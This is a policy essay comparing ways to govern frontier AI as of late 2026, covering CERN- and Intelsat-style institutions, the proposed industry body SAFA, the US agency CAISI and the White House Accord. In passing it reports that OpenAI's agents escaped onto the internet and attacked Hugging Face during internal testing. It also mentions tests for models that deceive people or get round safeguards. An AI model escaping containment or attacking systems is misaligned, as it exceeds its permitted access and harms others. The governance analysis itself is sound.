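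An EU joint undertaking, the legal form used by the supercomputing programme EuroHPC, would allow the laboratory to start quickly, but funding would be harder to arrange. The EU has announced a smaller scheme, RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), which the Centre for Future Generations thinks could become the laboratory's research hub if designed properly. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, board members of a European confederation of AI laboratories, argue in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what is needed.

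The laboratory would do the least of the three to prevent racing. The think tank wants it to improve Europe's competitiveness from the first day and to be capable of advancing the frontier later. The think tank hopes the laboratory's example will make other developers safer, but a successful laboratory of this kind would also compete with them. The argument about researchers' access to compute does not have this problem.

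### A consortium with a monopoly

Hausenloy and colleagues would remove MAGIC's competitors by having members ban training runs above a compute threshold everywhere else. Cloud companies would block customers' runs above that limit. The suggested threshold is $10^{24}$ operations, one-twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, so the ban would cover models smaller than some that companies had already released. Members would later track chips and stop exports to states that refused to comply.

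MAGIC would first try to match existing models with designs whose limits researchers could prove. It would move to slightly more capable models only if this succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. It could wait because no rival would be about to overtake it. *Taking control* (2023) supports the same consortium under a global compute cap for this reason.

The monopoly depends on detecting secret training runs, so the consortium would still need inspectors, though joint ownership seemed to make them less necessary. More efficient training methods would weaken the ban, as they would weaken Belfield's agency, so Hausenloy and colleagues propose lowering the threshold over time. They don't try to show that governments would agree to the ban.

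Secrecy could also leave member countries paying for research that their own scientists weren't allowed to see. MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it even with scientists from member states, because a technique that makes a small model safer without weakening it might make a large one far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest letting many states take part in the ban but few in the most advanced research. Scientific results such as new medicines would go to everyone, since sharing them costs little, and profits would follow if MAGIC eventually built general-purpose systems that it judged safe. They also accept that one closed institution might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative, though it would be somewhat less secure.

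### Belfield's allied project

Belfield would leave China out of this project too, again because of espionage. He prefers to compare it to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads with a private company as the main contractor. Allies receive different levels of technology and influence according to what they contribute. He admits that the programme is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

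The project would begin by ordering the next generation of AI chips in advance and using them for a trial run. If the trial went well, members would pay for larger clusters and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by having chipmakers sell their best chips only to the joint project. Participating countries could use the finished model through an interface. If security were strong enough, the project could also send copies of the model to licensed companies or public agencies, which would adapt them for local use.

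Allies would probably have no vote. Belfield expects the US to make the decisions after notifying or consulting them, because requiring consensus could lead to gridlock and the US could lose a majority vote. Allies' influence would come from being able to withdraw resources the project needs, such as Dutch chipmaking equipment, Taiwanese factories and Canadian energy. If the US excluded them altogether, they could threaten to start their own joint project, though Belfield doubts that countries relying on American military protection would go through with it.

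On seven criteria, he ranks the allied project against a purely private one and one run by the US government alone. The allied project comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostility and preventing misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, and several depend on the allies staying far enough ahead to take their time. His argument that the project would reduce racing is plausible within the alliance, but China would remain outside at least until the final stage, when members would seek agreements with adversaries.

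### How CERN pays and votes

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 because particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries. The *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* limits CERN to research of "a pure scientific and fundamental character" and closely related matters. It bars work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. These rules help to explain how countries on poor terms can cooperate there. For example, CERN (2017) listed both India and Pakistan as associate members.

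Members contribute roughly in proportion to their net national income, averaged over several years. If the members' contributions total $B$ and member $i$ has income $Y_i$, its contribution is approximately

$$c_i = B \times \frac{Y_i}{\sum_j Y_j}$$

Germany, the largest contributor to CERN, pays around a fifth of the total, but each state has one vote on the governing Council. The Council approves the budget and appoints the director-general, and many important decisions require a two-thirds majority. CERN's *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention* gives every member a seat on the Council's finance committee. The committee examines the budget estimates first, so even a small contributor can question spending before the Council votes. According to the Centre for Future Generations, countries commit to finance CERN for at least seven years, so it can plan machines that take longer to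 build than a government's term in office.

The think tank's laboratory would cost about €11 billion a year. Under this formula, a state with a fifth of the members' combined income would pay €2.2 billion of that and a state with 1% would pay €110 million. If each state had one vote, the larger one would pay twenty times as much for the same formal influence. Larger states may tolerate this at CERN because losing a vote on an accelerator doesn't threaten their economies or security. The United States would have far more to lose from a vote on who could use a frontier model.

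### Intelsat and votes according to use

The founders of Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, gave the United States much more control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US could have built a satellite network alone, but wanted partners because it sought a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to host ground stations or build their own. It also wanted to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that would mostly serve rich countries.

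The US, several European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964. Members invested capital and paid for the capacity they used. In exchange, they received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to technical information. They could also win contracts in proportion to their investment if their companies were competitive on price and quality. COMSAT, a private company set up under an act of Congress, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

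Votes depended on expected use, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, which helped the US because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%. New members could together receive at most 17%, taken proportionally from the founders, and Forethought gives the guaranteed American minimum as 50.5%. These figures don't quite fit, since reducing 60.1% by 17% leaves 49.9%. The initial share was probably 61%, which would leave 50.6%.

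Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%, rather than just a majority. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the US needed at least some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra 12.5% fell to 8.5% after sixty days without agreement. The US and those three countries could then proceed together, so the Europeans could not block a launch forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

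Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited region by 1969. The Europeans had accepted American dominance partly because the US promised to negotiate permanent agreements later, when the Europeans expected to have better technology and a stronger position. Those agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% regardless of how much the US used the system, took management away from COMSAT after a transition lasting until 1979, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. They also made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Satellite rivals and then fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

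Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, draws several lessons from this history. A technology with commercial and strategic value can have international owners. The leading state can benefit from sharing it, and weighted voting can give allies influence without requiring the leader to give up control. A small group can also move quickly if it leaves some disputes for later. The interim agreements came only two years after the American law that committed the US to an international system.

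Forethought does not claim that an international AGI project would be desirable, and it acknowledges several weaknesses in the comparison with Intelsat. AGI would matter more to armed forces than communications satellites did, so the US might share less of the technology. Export rules already made it hard for Intelsat to learn from military systems. Governments had also developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled the rockets, whereas private companies lead AI development and own nearly all the chips. But the US depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, so they could demand better terms, though negotiations might then take longer.

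### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a tentative plan based on the precedent. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The plan combines something like Belfield's alliance with MAGIC's monopoly, since the founders would ban frontier training outside the project. Unlike Belfield's proposal, it leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, even though Taiwanese factories make the best AI chips, because this might make China more willing to join later.

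Investment would determine votes. The US would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would receive 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Routine decisions would need a simple majority, which the US would have by itself. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

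The second condition, the count of founders, may provide nearly all of the other founders' protection. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and those shares were left out of the vote total, 77% would remain, and the American 52% would become $52/77$, or 67.5%, of the votes. The United States would then reach two-thirds alone, but it would still need five of the other eight founders to agree.

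Physical controls would support the voting rules. Half the computing capacity would be outside the US, each founding government could shut down the data centres, and, if the technology permits, the model would be encrypted so that two-thirds of the founders had to agree to unlock it. These controls are a serious attempt to deal with a leader that might stop needing its partners. Intelsat's permanent agreements came while the US still wanted allied cooperation. Under the plan for AGI, the permanent agreements could come as late as five years after the project succeeded, when the US might have much less reason to give up votes.

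### Commercial value, military value and company budgets

CERN's usual results are a poor guide to how members of a jointly owned laboratory would behave if it built a frontier model. The discovery of the Higgs boson had little immediate commercial or military use, and no member lost anything when the others learned of it. CERN did give away the World Wide Web, which had enormous commercial value, but it had not been set up to make such inventions. Chatham House, the British international affairs institute, notes that CERN has historically concentrated on fundamental science instead of technical standards or benchmarks, so it is also a weak precedent for an evaluator.

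A company can sell access to a frontier model and an army can use it, so members would care who received it first. Publishing everything, as CERN does, could also give anyone access to a dangerous model. The Centre for Future Generations proposes starting with open releases, moving to licences for vetted companies as the risks grow, and keeping the most dangerous models on the laboratory's own machines. That seems sensible, but the laboratory would abandon CERN's openness just as its work became most valuable. Intelsat is the better precedent here because it sold a service and had explicit rules about money and votes.

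The other difficulty is that companies spend far more. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Amazon later raised its plan to around $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026). At $1.15 to the euro, the think tank's full €35 billion is about $40 billion, which the four companies would spend in roughly twenty days. Not all of their spending goes to frontier AI, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. CERN, by contrast, costs less than 2 billion Swiss francs a year, and no company is building a bigger accelerator to compete with it.

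The Centre for Future Generations replies that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with modest resources, showed in early 2025 that the richest company doesn't always win. That is true, but richer companies can copy efficient methods and run them on more chips. Their spending also weakens Belfield's argument from cost. In 2024 he thought a company might have to risk its future to build a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, which would make government money attractive. Two years later, the largest companies are spending on that scale every year. An allied project could still offer them energy, security and priority access to chips, but it would have to persuade them to give up some control of investments they can already finance.

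Forethought's plan would be even more expensive. It involves training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project would have a clear lead and could slow down at dangerous moments. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends, and doubts that governments would readily put even that much into a single project, let alone $10 trillion.

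A shared cluster could be useful for safety research without competing at the frontier. If a quarter of the 310,000 chips the think tank proposes went to fundamental research, scientists would have the equivalent of nearly 80,000. They could run many experiments on models well below the frontier and publish the results without a developer's permission. Governments that wanted only this research could build something much smaller than the full €35 billion laboratory, although its findings might not hold for larger models that its researchers couldn't train or examine.

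## The case for a standards body run by the AI companies

The simplest argument for letting AI companies write the safety standards is that they employ most of the people who know how to train and examine the largest models. Good tests are also expensive. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis wrote that most of a standards body's money would probably have to come from industry, because the body would need world-class engineers and enough compute for large-scale testing. Hassabis co-founded the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and was running it when he published the essay in July 2026.

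Companies can also act sooner than legislatures. Dario Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move slowly, while AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A law that named particular tests would soon be out of date. Hassabis wants a standards body to revise its tests perhaps every three months and replace the ones that have become too easy. But legislators could leave the choice of tests to an agency, so speed is a weak argument against government oversight.

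Careful developers need some assurance that careless ones won't overtake them. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone. According to an article in Lawfare, Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause for a time if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made such coordination the second step of his September plan, after embedded evaluators and before any agreement with authoritarian governments. Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits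 to the speed of unchecked progress.

These are good reasons to have a common standard but weaker reasons for the companies to run it alone, which none of the three company heads who made the case had asked for. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their proposals. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body under federal oversight. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted an international forum led by the United States. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* also said that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning therefore looks like a second choice for all three. Its main attraction is that it could start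 work while governments are still deciding.

### From Hassabis's essay to a working group

The first proposal was Sam Altman's forum, which AI executives discussed with heads of state at the G7 summit in June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Altman then made the case for it in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that the forum would set standards, analyse what models can do, and make the technology available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Those that broke the rules could presumably lose access. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised governments to accept the offer if they and civil society have a part in setting the standards and the results are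 enforceable.

By then the companies had a more immediate reason to want written rules. In June the Trump administration had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to restrict its GPT-5.6 model at launch to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Unlike a sudden order, a test known in advance lets developers plan their releases, even if the test is strict.

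In his essay, published on 14 July, Hassabis proposed that developers at first volunteer their models for review up to thirty days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. It would consult the developers on the first tests, then later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough.

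Hassabis modelled the body on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the brokerage industry pays for FINRA, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted most board members to be independent and, ideally, the body to be working before the end of the year. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal, and a week later Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) described growing support.

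Only unnamed sources have described what happened next inside the White House. The Information relied on them for its report of 24 September, and the fullest summary of that report is a Chinese article, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). According to this account, the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Meanwhile, Congress was making little progress ahead of the November elections.

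Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, instead stresses the order's failure to win enough support within the administration. Both accounts could be true, since opposition from two such powerful executives might well have reduced officials' support for the order. Their general views are clear. Huang, for example, told a conference on 14 September that the prediction of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). But the claim that he and Zuckerberg stopped the order comes from anonymous sources.

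The evidence that the three companies are working together is firmer. On 15 September, OpenAI said publicly that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, The Straits Times reported. Three days earlier, Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown and linked it to his own proposal in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. The Information's unnamed sources gave the body's provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and reported the decision to go ahead without government oversight. Stan repeats both claims but warns that her publication had not verified the report.

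### What SAFA would do

According to the sources, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and specify how developers should carry out their existing safety promises.

Each company now judges its models by its own policy. Dünya's *Yapay zekâ devleri yarışta rakip, kontrolde ortak*, a Turkish newspaper report, lists Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. If two developers each announce that a model has passed its hacking tests, a customer can't tell whether the tests were equally hard. Under SAFA's standards, outside organisations would assess both models by the same criteria.

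Dünya reports that the planners are considering common rules on which incidents count as serious and which details a company must share. Serious incidents might include a model unexpectedly getting into another system or past its safety restrictions. The definition matters in cases like the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened in stages. A narrow rule might have required OpenAI to report only the break-in, while a broader one would also have covered its agents' earlier escape onto the internet, even if no break-in had followed.

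Auditors would need the right expertise, equipment and security, so a developer could no longer call a model independently tested just because it had paid an outsider to examine it. Turning promises into rules would be harder. Nobody can prove that a company has broken a promise to test "thoroughly", but it is much easier to check a promise to give a qualified tester the final version of a model for thirty days, with its safeguards both on and off. Rivals may be good at drafting such rules because each knows where the others could cut corners, though each also knows which rules would be inconvenient for itself.

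SAFA as reported is a good deal weaker than the body Hassabis proposed.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA according to unnamed sources, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government role | Federal oversight | No government oversight |
| Who tests | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories; outside auditors help | Outside organisations; SAFA's own role undecided |
| Consequence of failing | None at first; later, no release in the US | Not settled |
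| Models covered | All above a benchmark threshold, open or closed, from any country | Threshold not yet set; Meta and many open-model developers outside the first round |
| Slowing development | Could coordinate a slowdown | Not among the reported tasks |

The last row seriously weakens the argument about careful developers, because common tests would stop a rival from gaining time by testing less but not from training its next model faster. Amodei also wanted limits on pace, but acknowledged that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, partly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

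### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded an earlier industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It funds safety research, publishes good practices and helps its members share information about threats. It does not license models or decide whether a member may release one.

According to 李, SAFA's planners want a body with more power to act, which might take part in testing directly. Accrediting auditors would also add something new, since someone would have to reject firms that were not good enough. If SAFA only published guidance, it would be hard to say why the Forum couldn't do the same job. Companies can also write guidance elsewhere. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* mentions the company's work in an international standards committee and a US government consortium, and describes the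 Appia Foundation's efforts to make safety practices compatible across organisations and countries.

李 reports that one person who had been involved in the Forum's work was sceptical of the new plan. This person said that such organisations don't necessarily solve the problem, and that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new institution to respond to public worry. This is a single anonymous opinion, but it comes from someone who has seen the previous attempt. Meta, which joined the Forum, also isn't expected in SAFA's first round, so the new plan has a narrower base in that respect.

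### What the companies had not decided

The working group had not agreed on whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted it to supplement the tests run by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), because they doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up with increasingly complex models. The group had not settled how to divide the work or avoid duplicating it. To test models, SAFA would need access to the secrets of competing companies, including its own founders. It would need far less access if it only wrote standards, but it would then depend on testers that the developers might choose and pay.

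**Membership.** SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models, but the companies had not agreed on who could join or who would have to. Meta and the open-model developers could come under its standards later if their models crossed the threshold. Leaving out weaker models makes some sense, since a university laboratory can't afford the same tests as Google, and Hassabis would also exempt start-ups and academics. But he also told Axios that within eighteen months, open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous hacking abilities and pose graver biological and nuclear threats. A body that didn't include most developers of such models could do little about that danger.

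The choice of threshold would also affect competition. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he did not dispute the need for guardrails, only who would write them and whose interests they would protect, according to The Straits Times. Cohere later acted in line with this position by signing the Paris Declaration in November, according to BetaKit.

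**Enforcement.** Each of the three original proposals relied on something that a government or an international forum could withhold, such as permission to release a model. SAFA would have only milder penalties, perhaps withdrawing a certificate, publishing a breach or expelling a member. In the earlier example of two companies competing for a market, each gained 30 by skipping its safety tests, whatever the other did. The threat of losing a certificate would remove that incentive only if the loss exceeded 30. If auditors caught only half of the companies that skipped, the loss would have to exceed 60. Large customers might make a certificate that valuable by refusing to buy uncertified models, but there's no sign yet that they would.

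Amodei is more optimistic about voluntary pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is weak evidence because he is describing the good influence of a company he runs, but the mechanism is plausible while skilled researchers are scarce. It would work less well on a developer that could recruit without caring about its reputation for safety. Amodei seems to recognise this limit. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile commentary in The American Conservative, quotes his September essay calling regulation the most effective method because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate.

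**Leadership.** The group was discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. 李 names Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The companies had reportedly approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, but had not yet formally contacted everyone on the list. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both have the expertise that the companies say such a body needs, but they would also have conflicts of interest, because SAFA might have to accredit METR and judge OpenAI.

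### Still a plan in December 2026

SAFA is best regarded as a plan until one of the three AI companies behind it announces a launch. One news aggregator reported that it formally launched in October 2026, but this was probably a mistake. The Information's sources had given the end of the year as the earliest date, and a launch by three of the best-known AI companies would almost certainly have been widely covered.

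Its founders have also been pursuing other arrangements, sometimes separately. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration, but Google did not, according to BetaKit. In the same month, Amodei outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind. He still calls for international standards, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

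The American government has become involved again through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. These include the two companies whose heads reportedly opposed the draft order. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that officials met the six companies on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the accord. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. SAFA will probably not have decided what an auditor needs to know by 31 December, so the companies may hire their first auditors before it does.

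## The case for one national agency as the centre

A government can order a developer to hand over documents or answer questions under oath, which SAFA couldn't do even to its own founders. Most frontier developers are based in the United States, so an American agency could act without waiting for a treaty, and a company couldn't escape the agency's authority by giving up a membership. The Trump administration showed how extensive such government powers are in June, when it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models.

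Governments also have information about threats that they won't share with a company or a foreign inspector. If a model explains one step in making a dangerous virus, how much that matters depends on which steps have stopped real attackers, and much of the evidence is classified. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this argument for a federal agency, citing the government's classified intelligence, its expertise in hacking and weapons, and its secure computers.

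Other countries would get some of the benefit without running their own tests. Developers often sell the same model everywhere, so if an American agency persuades OpenAI to repair a fault before release, customers in Kenya get the repaired version too. Aviation worked roughly like this for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's aircraft, and regulators elsewhere largely accepted its findings.

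OpenAI wants AI standards to spread from Washington in a similar way. In July its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), described a national standard as groundwork for a US-led global framework in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. On 9 September the company called for mandatory national regulation, arguing that the US needed credible standards at home to lead abroad and that compatible international standards would be necessary (*OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, The Business Times). Twelve days later, on the day Finland and Norway launched their coalition, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the company's call for an international coalition. The Finnish and Norwegian text leaves UN member states to design an institution together, whereas under OpenAI's proposal, allies would presumably join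 something that Washington had already largely designed.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this too. In its blueprint, it asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks, which would leave the company with one set of American rules instead of several. But it said in September that it would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted.

### The agency OpenAI has in mind

The agency would be CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. CAISI already tests frontier models that developers volunteer. OpenAI wants Congress to make it permanent, fund it adequately and have its director report to a cabinet member. CAISI would write standards and certify private assessors, who would examine developers periodically instead of only before a release. The assessors' early priorities would include models that a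 company uses internally and progress towards AI that improves itself.

Once CAISI had enough staff and computing power, developers would have to submit the most capable models for testing before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but, unlike the agency Amodei wanted, could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself how to proceed. Federal agencies would also stop using frontier models that had not gone through a recognised evaluation, giving developers that wanted government contracts a further reason to cooperate.

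If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release its model without penalty. This would protect companies from a slow agency, but the strength of the law would depend on CAISI's budget, and Congress could weaken the requirement by keeping that budget flat. For example, if CAISI could test only two models within a thirty-day deadline and developers submitted five at once, three could legally be released untested.

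### CAISI and the June order

CAISI has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If each researcher cost $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, that would cover twenty-five people and leave nothing for compute. The government hired a director in April and dismissed them within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now does both jobs. CAISI also has a new official name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI.

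President Trump's order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the central role to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency. Officials had sixty days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to select. The order authorises no licensing or approval requirement. It gives NIST's director a part in the consultations and doesn't mention CAISI.

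Earlier drafts reportedly allowed ninety days for testing. A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, describes the shorter period as a compromise between national security officials and opponents of regulation.

Officials presented the resulting framework to leading companies on 4 August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) draws its details from unnamed sources and other press reports. The framework apparently covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, though one source said neither condition was clearly defined. Officials from several agencies would run the reviews. Both supporters and opponents of regulation disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal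 rules, objected that only companies could read the rulebook. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, said the arrangement amounted to a licensing regime.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. That would exclude the Chinese models that Nolan describes as Washington's greatest worry, though a voluntary American review could hardly have covered them anyway, since DeepSeek has no obligation to send its next model to the NSA. Unless talks with Beijing produced earlier access, an American agency would have to test the model after release, when others already had copies.

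The timing is also a problem for American models. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so a review just before launch would have come too late. The framework would reportedly limit employees' access to a model during the review, which might reduce the risk for up to thirty days but would not affect the months of internal use before that.

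### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, makes the companies responsible for most of the checking. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers in the one-page document:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from gaining unintended access to computer systems.
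2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls and monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

If the internal team overlooks a fault, the auditor might find it, and if managers ignore the auditor, the board committee might intervene. But the company chooses its own auditor. An auditor could also confirm that a company had followed its controls even if those controls were poor. The Accord requires controls to be "robust", but as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out, it doesn't establish who would judge that.

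The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Cato Institute thinks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, could still punish companies that break their public promises. That would give the Accord some force, but not over new developers that never signed it. The Institute also worries that nothing limits the government's response to a breach, which could range from a fine to another export-control order. Companies can't easily plan when they don't know what counts as a breach or what the penalty would be.

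The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to coordinate the government's side. President Trump announced it on 4 October, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its chair. Its other leaders are the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its report on AI's risks and opportunities should therefore arrive around 12 February 2027.

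At its first meeting the Force commissioned a separate study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It did not discuss new rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites. One of its vice chairs, the Pentagon's Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches and other incidents. This could be the most useful part of the plan, because a government can demand reports that companies would hesitate to give their rivals. In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton against foreign and criminal misuse, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*. The Associated Press reported that, as of early November, the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were carrying out the Accord.

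### The bills in Congress

Congress could turn these arrangements into law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the House Science Committee advanced a bill on 25 June that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had also drafted a broader Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, mentioned in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Trahan also co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight in a civilian framework. She told Nolan that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

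Several bipartisan proposals would require testing before deployment, independent audits or incident reports, and some include ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November, according to a summary of an article by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one.

New York's governor launched a state programme to test AI models in November, with more than eighty scientists and access to a $500 million computing partnership. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly. A federal agency with a legal right to access unreleased models would learn more, even with less computing power.

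### Separating standards, tools and tests

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing an oversight body's work into three functions with separate structures and funding. They were responding to Hassabis's proposal, but the same conflicts could arise in a government agency.

**Specifications** define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Nguyen and colleagues would fund this work only with neutral, non-industry money, because a company that financed it could push for a definition that its models already met. Suppose a standard allows a model to succeed in up to 5% of attempts to break into a test network, and the leading developer's model succeeds in 8%. Raising the limit to 10% would be much cheaper for the developer than improving the model.

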